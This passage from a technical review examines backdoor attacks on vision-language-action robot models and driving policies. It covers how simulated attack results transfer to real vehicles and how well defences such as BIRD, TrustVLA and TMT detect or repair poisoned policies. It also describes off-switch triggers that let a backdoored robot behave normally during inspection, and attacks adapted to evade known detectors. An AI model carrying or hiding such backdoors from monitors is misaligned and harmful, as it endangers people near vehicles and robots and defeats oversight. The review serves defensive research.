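| *TrapVLA* | ROKAE arm | 240 | Clean and poisoned policies without the phrase, 60 runs each | Gripper opened or closed at the chosen point in about 98% |
| Li and colleagues (BackdoorVLA) | Franka arm | 200 trials, split unclear | Poisoned policies without the trigger | Completed the attacker's task in 50% |

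The trials measured outcomes too different to compare, such as leaving a lane at 1 km/h and placing a cup on a plate. Their controls also vary. Only Burbano and colleagues clearly ran an unpoisoned system with the trigger present, as the four-condition test requires.

None of the vehicle trials in the table clearly took place in public traffic, and none used an ordinary production car. The beta-test vehicle that hit the boxes drove in an enclosed zone with no other traffic. Han and colleagues don't say whether other vehicles were using the road area where they tested. The table may not include every test, so other researchers may have tried a backdoor on a public road or in a production car.

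Researchers could make the four-condition test more realistic by running it on a closed track like those carmakers already use to test emergency braking with soft dummy pedestrians and dummy cars. They could then record the vehicle's speed when it hits the dummy.

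## Whether simulated results hold on physical systems

Researchers have tested few backdoors on real vehicles or robots, so most estimates of their harm come from simulation. The reliability of these estimates depends on the reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the corresponding physical setting. The size and direction of this gap vary because a simulator can make some parts of an attack too easy and leave out others.

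### From trigger to harm

On a real road, a backdoor causes harm only if several steps happen in order. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the chance that a step happens if the previous steps have happened.

- **Capture:** the camera records the trigger clearly enough (0.9).
- **Recognition:** the model responds to the trigger with the payload (0.8).
- **Propagation:** the vehicle's other software passes the error on to the steering or brakes (0.5).
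- **Harm:** the resulting movement injures someone or damages something (0.5).

Write $S$, $R$, $E$ and $H$ for these four events. The chance of harm is then

$$P(H)=P(S)\,P(R\mid S)\,P(E\mid S,R)\,P(H\mid S,R,E)=0.9\times0.8\times0.5\times0.5=0.18$$

The camera captures the trigger in 90% of encounters, but only 18% of encounters end in harm. A test that pastes the trigger onto recorded images would give a success rate of 80%. In a simulator that draws the trigger perfectly and has no emergency brake, capture and propagation are certain, so 40% of runs would end in harm. If the simulated streets are also nearly empty, so that only one wrong movement in ten hits anything, the figure would be 8%.

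Measuring each step in a separate experiment can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the model always recognises the trigger by day, but other software passes on only 10% of the errors. At night, the model recognises the trigger 60% of the time, and the other software passes on 90% of the errors. If half of the encounters are at night, the averages are still 80% and 50%, but both steps happen in 32% of cases, not the 40% found by multiplying the averages. The chance of harm is therefore 14.4%, not 18%.

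### Why cars still stopped at attacked signs

An older study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), shows that an attack can often fool a detector yet fail to cause harm. The study tested five combinations of a detector and a printed patch that hides a stop sign from it. None of the detectors had a backdoor.

Researchers put full-size printed signs beside a road, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m away, and measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and deleted its detections of the sign at the same rates. The car's tracker, planner and controller came partly from the open-source driving systems Apollo and openpilot.

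The patches hid the sign in 5% to 71% of images, averaged over all distances. Yet the car never crossed the stop line in the reported runs, ten each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The patches hid the sign mainly at distances where the car did not yet need to brake. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop. One patch hid the sign in most images taken from more than 20 m away, but between 15 and 20 m the detector still found it in 90.4% of images.

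The tracker then made the remaining errors harmless. With Apollo's settings, it starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If the detector misses the object in 9.6% of images and each miss is independent, the chance of six misses in a row is less than one in a million.

The highest component score, 71%, is also mostly due to misses that the detector makes without the patch. That detector never found the sign from more than 20 m away, even without a patch. Averaged over the same distances, it missed an unpatched stop sign in about 66% of images, so the patch added only about 5 percentage points.

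Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the patches, tuning them only for distances at which a missed sign affects whether the car can stop. They also matched the mix of sign sizes used in tuning to what a moving camera records. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ is $s=Lf/D$ wide in the image, where $f$ is the focal length, so a car approaching at constant speed records each size with a frequency proportional to $1/s^2$. It collects about four times as many images with the sign around 50 pixels wide as around 100 pixels wide.

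With both changes, the average violation rate rose from 0% to about 70%. For one patch at 35 mph, the violation rate rose from 0% to 100%, although the patch's success rate on images rose only from 41% to 62%.

The original 0% also depended on how hard the car braked. When the researchers reduced the braking from 6 to 3.4 m/s², one of the original patches caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with the settings from another system, Autoware. At that speed, the car needs about 36 m to stop with the gentler braking, rather than about 20 m, so the tracker has to find the sign much sooner.

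The researchers deleted detections at random in each image. In real video, glare or an awkward angle can hide a sign for many images in a row, which would make the tracker lose it more often. They also tested a patterned T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian. Even with the original pattern, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs. They report no runs with an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

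### What production cars remember

Attacks that hide signs mostly failed in later tests on production cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested earlier attacks on four vehicle models from brands popular in the United States. The researchers prepared the patches using publicly available detectors because they couldn't examine the cars' own software. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, detector and vehicle. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

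One likely reason is that these cars remember signs. After a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past, however long that takes. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If there are $n$ independent chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, then

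$$P(\text{hide})=p^n\qquad\qquad P(\text{create})=1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p=0.9$ and $n=10$, the attack hides a sign 35% of the time but creates a false one almost every time.

The same calculation applies to a backdoor like the one in *BadNets*, which made a detector read about 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. In a car with this kind of memory, such a backdoor would hide the stop sign on about a third of approaches but store a false speed limit on nearly all of them. It is unknown how the car would handle two different signs stored at the same place.

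Wang, Xie and colleagues tested real cars and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. They didn't measure whether any of the cars would have driven through a junction.

### The same laps in simulation and on a track

To measure the reality gap, a researcher has to run the same test in simulation and on a physical system. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) did this in *Mind the Gap!* with a 1:16 scale car on an 11 m indoor track and a simulated copy of both. They trained three kinds of lane-keeping model, each once on real images and once on simulated ones, and then ran 642 single laps.

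In 72 of the laps, the researchers added an adversarial pattern to the camera images to push the car left or right. In the others, they added ordinary disturbances such as blur, fog and noise. They scored each lap by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early this happened. The table compares matching pairs of simulated and real laps.

| Disturbance | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse in reality |
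|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern (36 pairs) | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Ordinary disturbance (285 pairs) | 165 | 44 | 76 |

The adversarial pattern generally affected driving more in simulation, while ordinary disturbances tended to affect it more in the real world. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images makes the adversarial pattern less effective. The pattern's effect differed most for a model called Chauffeur, which left the simulated track in 8 of 12 attacked laps and the real track in none.

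The 20 matching results are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Twelve of them come from one model, DAVE-2, which left the track and failed to recover in every attacked lap in both settings. Because the attack always caused the worst possible result, those twelve can't show a difference between the settings.

The software added the pattern after the camera had taken each image, so the study doesn't show whether a camera would capture a printed pattern. The real and simulated cars also used separately trained models, so some of the difference between their results may come from the training.

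Without any disturbance, the steering commands in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars followed measurably different paths. A backdoor study that compared only the model's commands could therefore miss a difference in where the vehicle goes.

### Mixing real and simulated parts

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced parts of the simulation one at a time. They also used a small car, and ran it in four ways:

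- **Software simulation:** the car, its surroundings and its sensor data are all simulated.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** a real car moves across a real floor but receives simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality:** a real car receives real sensor data with simulated objects added.
- **Real driving:** nothing is simulated.

The researchers tested a camera-based end-to-end model, trained on real images, and a modular system that found obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor. Neither system failed when the obstacles were easy to avoid. The table shows how many runs in the harder tests ended in a collision or lane departure.

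| System and test | Software simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Laser, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Laser, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

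The same camera-based model failed one test only in software simulation and another only in reality. The samples are small, though, and a split as uneven as 0 of 8 and 4 of 8 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every test. The results suggest the main problem was the simulated sensor data. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions, its real failures fell from 4 of 8 to none.

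The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one. Its left-turn radius was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m, while its right-turn radius was only 0.16 m too small. Simulation would therefore greatly exaggerate how sharply a backdoor made this car swerve left, but would be roughly accurate for a swerve to the right.

### What counts as validation

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes false alarms, failures that occur only in simulation, from false confidence, which results when a simulator misses failures that occur in reality. Both problems occurred with the small car.

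According to the review, using real equipment or real data doesn't by itself show that a simulated result holds in reality. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, for example, a real car failed all five runs of a test that it always passed with real images. The evidence has to match the claim, so a claim that a car would hit someone needs evidence about the car's other software, its braking and the people nearby.

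Of the reviewed studies, 94% reported some form of validation or measurement, but only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those studies don't necessarily show that an error in one group causes an error in another. The review also counted 56 studies of camera perception but only 12 of how realistically simulators represent pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Researchers have therefore paid much less attention to how a wrong movement leads to an injury than to whether a camera image looks right.

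### Which simulator features matter for robot arms

For robot arms, making simulated training scenes look realistic may matter less than varying where things are in them. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an unpoisoned VLA model entirely in simulation, varying one feature of the scenes at a time, and ran it on a real two-armed robot for more than 10,000 trials in total.

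With no variation, the robot completed an average of about 7% of its real tasks. The average rose to 13% with varied lighting, 15% with varied backgrounds, 21% with varied camera positions, and 27% with varied table heights. With all four variations and extra objects on the table, it was 38%.

More realistic rendering also helped, but settings above medium added little. More realistic physics helped less. Training by trial and error in the simulator made a larger difference, raising the average real-world success rate from 5.6% to 33.4% without any variation in the scenes.

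The gap between simulated and real success rates also depended heavily on the task. With every feature varied in training, the model rang a bell in 54% of unfamiliar simulated scenes and 50% of real trials. When it had to hit a block with a hammer, the rates were 49% in simulation and 11.5% in real trials. No single conversion factor would fit both tasks, so there is little reason to expect one for backdoor success rates.

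These results suggest that a trigger planted with the camera in one position might stop working when the owner moves the camera. An attacker might avoid this by varying the camera position in the poisoned data. However, Jin and colleagues didn't test a backdoor, and a model may recognise a simple trigger even when it has become too inaccurate to use a hammer.

### Why simulation can err in either direction

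Simulated tests can overstate harm because the trigger is often cleaner than it would be in reality. Software can draw the same patch in every image, at full brightness and without blur. But in the full-size vehicle trial with the picture of a dog, the camera system missed the picture in 2 of 10 runs.

Many simulated vehicles and robots also lack safeguards that real ones might have, such as automatic emergency braking or a limit on how hard an arm can push. These safeguards wouldn't stop every payload. Automatic emergency braking is designed to prevent a collision ahead, so it can't help if the payload makes the car stop suddenly with a lorry close behind.

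A simulator can only show accidents that its scenes make possible. However often a researcher repeats a simulation, a robot arm swinging a knife can't injure anyone in a kitchen with no people, and a swerving car can't hit a cyclist on a road with none.

An average over many simulated scenes can also understate the danger of a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose more dangerous scenes, such as a busy crossing, a wet evening or a fast road. The attacker may be able to try again. If each encounter has an 18% chance of causing harm and the encounters are independent, the chance of harm in at least one of ten encounters is 86%.

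A simulated attack success rate is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often a real vehicle or robot would carry out the payload, unless the attacker has prepared the trigger for real conditions. If the simulated scenes contain no people, the rate is of little use for estimating injuries.

### What applies to backdoors

None of the six studies introduced in this section tested a poisoned model, but some of their findings apply directly to backdoor attacks. A tracker or a memory for signs receives only the detector's output, so it treats a mistake the same way whether a patch or a backdoor caused it. The findings about braking distance and turning also carry over, because they concern the vehicle rather than the attack. All these findings apply only to vehicles with similar components, and an end-to-end model may have no separate tracker to correct its mistakes.

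Success rates for adversarial attacks apply to backdoors only by analogy. The patches that failed on production cars had been designed for other models. Backdoors may work more reliably, as they did on robot arms in *AttackVLA*. The adversarial pattern in the small-car study depended on small changes to the image, which real noise can disrupt. A backdoored model, however, can learn to recognise a large, obvious trigger in many conditions.

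The most direct evidence comes from Rathbun and colleagues, who moved poisoned policies from a simulator to real robots, but their trials didn't measure how much weaker or stronger the backdoor became.

### A matched experiment

A researcher could measure that change by running the same models through the same scenes in simulation and on a closed track. The test might use a printed roadside logo as the trigger, a swerve as the payload and a soft dummy as the pedestrian. The researcher would decide beforehand what counts as harm, such as hitting the dummy at more than 10 km/h.

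In each setting, a clean and a poisoned model would drive with and without the logo. Let $b$ be the harm that the backdoor adds, calculated by the four-condition test. The reality gap for this attack is then

$$\text{gap}=b_{\text{simulated}}-b_{\text{real}}$$

Suppose the poisoned car harms the dummy in 18% of triggered runs on the track and 40% in simulation, and harm occurs in 3% of runs in every other condition. The backdoor then adds 15 percentage points on the track and 37 in simulation, a gap of 22 points. With 100 real runs per condition and thousands of simulated ones, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly 12 to 32 points. The 400 real runs would take about 33 hours at five minutes each, the average Stocco and colleagues used for their small car. A full-size vehicle would probably take much longer.

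The researcher should start the runs from the same positions and speeds in simulation and on the physical system, include logos that resemble the trigger, and divide the runs among several clean and several poisoned models.

Researchers could locate the source of the gap between simulated and real results by recording the vehicle's camera images, the model's output, the commands sent to the wheels and any impact. If the model responds to the logo in 95% of simulated runs but only 60% of real ones, either the camera isn't capturing the logo well enough or the model isn't recognizing it. Checking the recorded images would help show which. If the model responds equally often but the real car swerves less, the cause is the other software or the vehicle's motion. Repeating the runs with emergency braking switched off would show how much harm it prevents.

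Testing a real car with a simulated pedestrian, a form of mixed reality, could make part of this safer. The logo should still be a real printed board, because if it were added to the image digitally, the camera would not have to capture it. The software would also have to add the pedestrian to the data from every sensor that the emergency brake uses. Otherwise, the brake would have nothing to detect, and the test would overstate the harm.

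Tests with dummies or simulated pedestrians can't show whether a real person would jump out of the way, or whether a passenger would grab the wheel in time. Researchers would have to estimate those chances from traffic records or separate studies of how people react.

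## How well defences work

Depending on what they can access, developers can screen the data before training, inspect or repair the finished model, or monitor the model while it runs. Someone who downloads a checkpoint doesn't see its training data, and someone who pays to use a model on another company's computers usually can't see its internals either.

### Screening the training data

The simplest defence is to delete training samples that look odd. This works only if poisoned samples look different from clean ones, and neither of the two methods Yu and Liu tried in their driving experiments could tell them apart.

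Another approach is to accept that some of the training data may be poisoned and limit its influence. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues certify policies trained on recorded runs against an attacker who may have altered some of those runs in any way. One way to get such a guarantee is to divide the recordings into 100 groups, train a policy on each, and let the policies vote, so that each poisoned recording can affect only one vote. If 70 policies vote to brake and 30 vote to drive on, an attacker needs more than 20 poisoned recordings to reverse the result.

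Many robot datasets are too small for a defence that splits the data among policies and takes a majority vote on their actions. If 200 demonstrations were split among 100 policies, each policy would learn from only two. Policies with continuous actions also rarely output exactly the same action, so there may be no majority.

Smoothing, DP-SGD and the controller defences in *BADControl* also act during training, and had mixed results.

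### Why methods for image classifiers fit poorly

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, checks a trained classifier for backdoors. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to any image. If "speed limit" needs a patch of only 20 pixels and every other label needs at least 500, the model probably has a backdoor.

Defences that check each possible label are hard to apply to a robot arm, because even ten settings for each of an action's seven numbers would give 10 million combinations. Some payloads also have no fixed target, because the attacker only wants the task to fail. Defences that measure a trigger's size in pixels can't measure one made of two overtaking cars.

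STRIP, the other method, checks each input while the model runs. It blends the incoming image with several others and measures how much the model's labels vary. Blends of a clean stop sign image should get various labels, but blends of an image containing the trigger may all get the attacker's label.

This blending test can both raise false alarms and miss attacks on driving or robot models. A clean car on a straight road may steer the same way for every blend, which looks suspicious, while a backdoor that causes erratic movement may produce varied outputs, which look normal. Blending a single image also can't reveal a trigger that occurred earlier, such as a lane change two seconds before.

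*TMT* adapted STRIP to robot arms and tested it on tasks not used to set the alarm threshold. STRIP detected 22.6% of triggered runs for BadVLA, 4.0% for GoBA and 0.8% for DropVLA. For GoBA, in about 94% of possible pairs of a triggered and a normal run, STRIP gave the triggered run the more suspicious score. But the threshold set on familiar tasks was wrong for unfamiliar ones, so almost every GoBA-triggered run went undetected.

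### BIRD: searching for what the policy values

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, designed an inspection method for reinforcement learning. The defender has the finished policy, its value function and a trigger-free environment, but knows nothing about the attack. BIRD assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by paying high rewards for the payload, so the value function should rate triggered scenes highly. It therefore searches for a change $\Delta$ to the observations that raises the value:

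$$\max_\Delta\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[V(s+\Delta)\big]$$

Penalties favour changes that are small and compact, like a patch. BIRD then adds the change to every observation, runs the policy, and compares the average return with the return from normal runs:

$$\phi=\frac{\bar\eta(\pi,\Delta)-\bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar\eta$ is the average return and $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in return. The change should help a clean policy or have no effect. If $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower, BIRD classifies the policy as backdoored, then resets some of its neurons and retrains it.

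Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on three attacks in ten environments and report nearly perfect detection. But its assumptions don't hold for some later attacks. SleeperNets, published a year later, gives triggered scenes a low value, so a search for high values would lead away from the trigger. A test that looks for a fall in reward would also miss a backdoor like the one in *PNAct*, whose trigger raised the reward.

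BIRD also needs an untampered value function, which a dishonest supplier could alter or withhold. Policies trained only by imitation, including many VLA models, don't have a value function.

### Repairing a robot model

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two general repair methods on poisoned OpenVLA models. The first resets the 20% of the model's modules that have changed most from a clean original. It had almost no effect on the BadVLA attack. Against INFUSE, it raised task success with the trigger present from zero to 77.2% on LIBERO-Spatial, but only to 1.0% on LIBERO-Goal. The second method, fine-pruning, removes suspicious units from the network. A fine-pruned INFUSE model completed none of 500 LIBERO-Spatial tasks even without the trigger.

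A third method, from *TMT*, worked much better. It trains a copy of the poisoned model to act the same way when the trigger is present as the original does when it is absent. On LIBERO-10, the task success rate with the trigger present rose from below 1% to between 92.2% and 95.5% for the BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA attacks. The success rate without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. However, the training needs matching scenes with and without the trigger, so the model's owner must already know what the trigger is.

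### The provable defence

In Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, the defender leaves the poisoned policy $\pi^\dagger$ alone and cleans what it sees:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(s)=\pi^\dagger(P_E\,s)$$

The defender first records trigger-free observations and finds the directions in which they vary, which span the safe subspace $E$. The projection $P_E$ then removes the part of each new observation that lies outside $E$. For example, if one corner of a game's screen is always black, a bright patch there lies outside $E$, so the projection erases it.

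Bharti and colleagues prove that the cleaned policy's return stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible if the number of clean observations is of the order of

$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of values in each observation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Halving the permitted loss $\varepsilon$ requires four times as much data, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 10,000 times as much. This is a worst-case bound, and much less may be enough. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the idea to software that controls radio networks, used 2,048 clean states by default but reports full recovery with only eight.

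The guarantee requires the trigger to lie entirely outside the safe subspace. According to *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), ordinary observations must also vary only within limits outside that subspace, and a small change in the policy's input must not cause an abrupt change in its output. Bharti and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, where a patch can easily meet the first condition. On a road, every part of the camera image varies, so a roadside logo may lie largely inside the safe subspace. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) therefore studies triggers that look like ordinary observations but depend on a very rare combination of conditions.

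Later defences try to cover more kinds of trigger. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) report much better results than earlier methods. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) and *PolicyGuard* (2026) both act while the policy runs, and *PolicyGuard* considers both patches and another agent's actions as triggers.

### TrustVLA: finding and erasing the trigger

TrustVLA monitors a robot model without retraining it. The owner needs access to the model's internals and a few normal runs, but no examples of the trigger. The method has five steps:

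1. **Measure uncertainty.** The model divides each image into small regions. For each region and each layer of the network, TrustVLA calculates an uncertainty of $V/(E+2V)$, where $V$ is the size of the model's vocabulary and $E$ is the total evidence for all its possible outputs.
2. **Compare with normal runs.** A score $R$ rises when uncertainty is unusually low, evidence is unusually strong, or the first layer's uncertainty varies unusually across the image. TrustVLA raises an alarm if $R$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ set from normal runs.
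3. **Find candidate regions.** It looks for regions that receive more attention in the model's late layers than in the network as a whole. A candidate can cover at most about 6% of the image.
4. **Mask and check.** It hides each candidate $S$ in turn and recalculates the score. A candidate passes only if $R(M_S(X))\le\tau$, where $M_S(X)$ is the image with that region hidden.
5. **Fill in the image.** It replaces the chosen region with a plausible background and gives the new image to the model. If no candidate passes, it reports a failure so that the robot can stop.

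The uncertainty pattern changes because the trigger increases the evidence everywhere. If two regions have evidence of $V$ and $2V$, their uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.25. Ten times the evidence in both lowers the uncertainties to 0.08 and 0.05 and narrows the gap between them.

The masking test shows that a region drives the score, but not directly that it drives the robot's action. The better evidence for that is whether the robot completes its task after the repair. Fu and colleagues ran 500 triggered and 500 ordinary episodes for each attack on each suite:

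| Suite | BadVLA detected | Triggered task success after repair | INFUSE detected | Triggered task success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 100% | 97.6% | 100% | 97.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100% | 90.6% | 100% | 97.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.8% | 88.6% | 100% | 93.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 100% | 84.0% | 100% | 86.6% |

Without the defence, the success rate on triggered tasks was zero in every row. The defence raised no false alarms in 2,000 ordinary episodes for either attack, and the defended models still completed 92.4% to 99.0% of ordinary tasks.

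The low false alarm rate depends on having enough normal runs. In a separate test on stored measurements, the rate fell from 17.2% with five normal samples to 2.5% with 40.

On a real robot arm running π0.5, with a purple block as the trigger, the poisoned model completed 1 of 30 trials on each of two tasks. With TrustVLA, it completed 15 of 30 trials of putting strawberries in a bowl and 24 of 30 of stacking blocks. The study reports an attack success rate of only 11.8% for the strawberry task with TrustVLA, although half of the trials failed. The rate is low because it is measured relative to the 17 of 30 trials that the poisoned model completed without the trigger. The clean model completed 26.

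The repair also takes time. On LIBERO-Spatial with BadVLA, the defence added an average of 18 milliseconds to each decision in ordinary runs and 49 milliseconds in triggered ones. But it searched for a trigger in only 7.5% of the triggered decisions, so each search probably took about 0.4 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel almost 6 m.

Erasing part of the image would be especially risky in a car. If TrustVLA erased the delivery rider that serves as BadDreamer's trigger, the car might drive on as if the road were empty, which is what the attacker wants. A false alarm could also erase a pedestrian. Fu and colleagues didn't test driving, and their claims cover only visual triggers in a small part of the image, not phrases, poses or objects that the robot needs for its task.

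### TMT: detecting backdoors on unfamiliar tasks

A detector that learns what normal runs look like may raise an alarm whenever the robot does something new. *TMT* addresses this with two networks trained only on normal runs.

The first learns what the model's internal inputs usually look like, given the inputs at the previous decision. The second learns how the model's layers usually transform them. For layer $\ell$, it predicts the change

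$$\Delta_\ell=\frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $H_\ell$ is the internal representation at that layer and $\sigma_\ell$ is the typical size of the change. The idea is that a new task changes the inputs, but the model should still process them in a familiar way. TMT raises an alarm if either network's error exceeds its threshold.

The researchers fitted TMT and ten other detectors on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested them on the others. The model was OpenVLA-OFT.

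| Attack | TMT: detected | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: detected | TrustVLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 18.0% | 50.86% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA worked well on BadVLA, an attack its developers had studied, but raised more false alarms than true ones on GoBA. Unfamiliar tasks explain only part of this, because even when the researchers fitted TrustVLA on all the tasks, it detected only 18.6% of GoBA runs and raised false alarms in 22.2% of normal runs. GoBA makes the arm carry out a coherent task, while BadVLA causes disruption, so the two attacks may leave different signs inside the model.

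TMT can work this well on unfamiliar tasks only after the robot has encountered the trigger on a familiar task and TMT has detected it. TMT then chooses one pair of layers for its second network to monitor, and this network provided almost all the detection on unfamiliar tasks. For GoBA, the first network alone detected only 0.57% of triggered runs. *TMT* also describes the comparison as post hoc, so the researchers may have made some choices after seeing results.

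On a real robot arm, TMT detected every GoBA run on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. A much simpler detector that used only the robot's joint and gripper readings did equally well, so this test was probably easy.

TMT raises an alarm but doesn't correct the robot's action, and the study doesn't measure task success after an alarm. For DropVLA, the alarm came an average of 5.7 decisions after the trigger appeared. If each decision covers eight movements and the arm makes 20 movements a second, this delay is about 2.3 seconds, much longer than the 0.3 seconds a dropped mug takes to fall 40 cm to the table.

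### When nearly every alarm is false

Even a low false alarm rate can make a detector hard to use, because triggers are rare. Suppose a detector catches every triggered episode and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones, and one episode in 100,000 contains the trigger. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{1\times0.00001}{1\times0.00001+0.01\times0.99999}\approx0.001$$

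In 100,000 episodes, there is one true alarm and about 1,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. A tester would need about 300,000 normal episodes without an alarm to be 95% confident of a rate that low. TrustVLA's 2,000 episodes without an alarm show only that the false alarm rate for each attack's model is probably below 0.15% on familiar tasks.

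A robot arm can often stop safely and wait for someone to check it, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. Suppose an episode is one trip, and a triggered trip without the detector has an 18% chance of injuring someone. Over 100,000 trips, the detector then prevents at most 0.18 injuries and causes 1,000 unnecessary stops. If more than about one in 5,600 of those stops injures someone, the detector causes more injuries than it prevents.

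When a detector raises an alarm, slowing down or handing control to a simpler driving system might be safer than stopping, but the simpler system must not depend on the same poisoned model. An attacker who only wants cars to stop could also set off the detector without a backdoor.

An alarm is more likely to be genuine if the owner has reason to expect an attack. If one trip in 100 contained the trigger, about half of the same detector's alarms would be genuine.

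### Backdoors with an off switch

Syeda and Elmahallawy designed attacks in which one marker in the robot's instruction activates the payload and another suppresses it, even when the physical trigger is present. Someone who controls the instruction could therefore make the robot behave normally during an inspection.

On two recorded robot datasets, the two attacks with this off switch succeeded in 63% to 71% of triggered tests. When the suppressing marker was present, the payload never appeared. Isolation Forest, a detector that looks for unusual actions, flagged only 1% to 18% of triggered inputs from these attacks, compared with 96% to 98% for State Backdoor, an earlier attack.

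These detection rates come from different attacks, so they don't show that the off switch caused the drop. The new attacks' actions were also much closer to normal ones, which probably explains most of the drop. A third attack, without an off switch, had a detection rate of 11% on one of the datasets.

Two other detectors still flagged both attacks on these datasets. One compares the distribution of the robot's actions with and without the trigger. The other repeats a triggered input and checks whether the payload appears again. Both are hard to use in practice because the owner would need examples of triggered inputs and, for the second, would also need to know the payload.

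On OpenVLA in LIBERO, the attacks evaded the first of these detectors but succeeded less often, in 24% to 50% of tests. Syeda and Elmahallawy have shown only scripted movements on a real robot.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a detector works can train the backdoor to avoid it. The tests of this are limited:

- **The provable defence:** its guarantee holds for an attacker who knows about the projection, but only if the trigger stays outside the safe subspace. An informed attacker could choose one that doesn't.
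- **BIRD:** Chen and colleagues tested two attacks adapted to it and report that it still worked.
- **PolicyCleanse:** *PolicyCleanse* (2022), a method that searches for opponents' actions that trigger a backdoor, acknowledges that adapted attacks can weaken it. The researchers argue that such attacks would also be less effective and easier to notice.
- **Isolation Forest:** Syeda and Elmahallawy chose the strength of their image pattern partly because it gave the lowest detection rate, so their result is close to a test against an informed attacker.
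- **TrustVLA:** Fu and colleagues trained BadVLA with a penalty for producing unusual internal measurements.
- **TMT:** the study reports no test of this kind.

In the TrustVLA test, the detector still caught all 50 triggered episodes at each of two penalty strengths, with no false alarms in 50 normal ones. But the penalty targeted only the measurements behind the alarm and did nothing to hide the trigger from the search for a region to erase. The test also covered only one attack on LIBERO-Spatial, the suite where TrustVLA repaired BadVLA most successfully. Fu and colleagues don't claim that the method withstands informed attackers in general.
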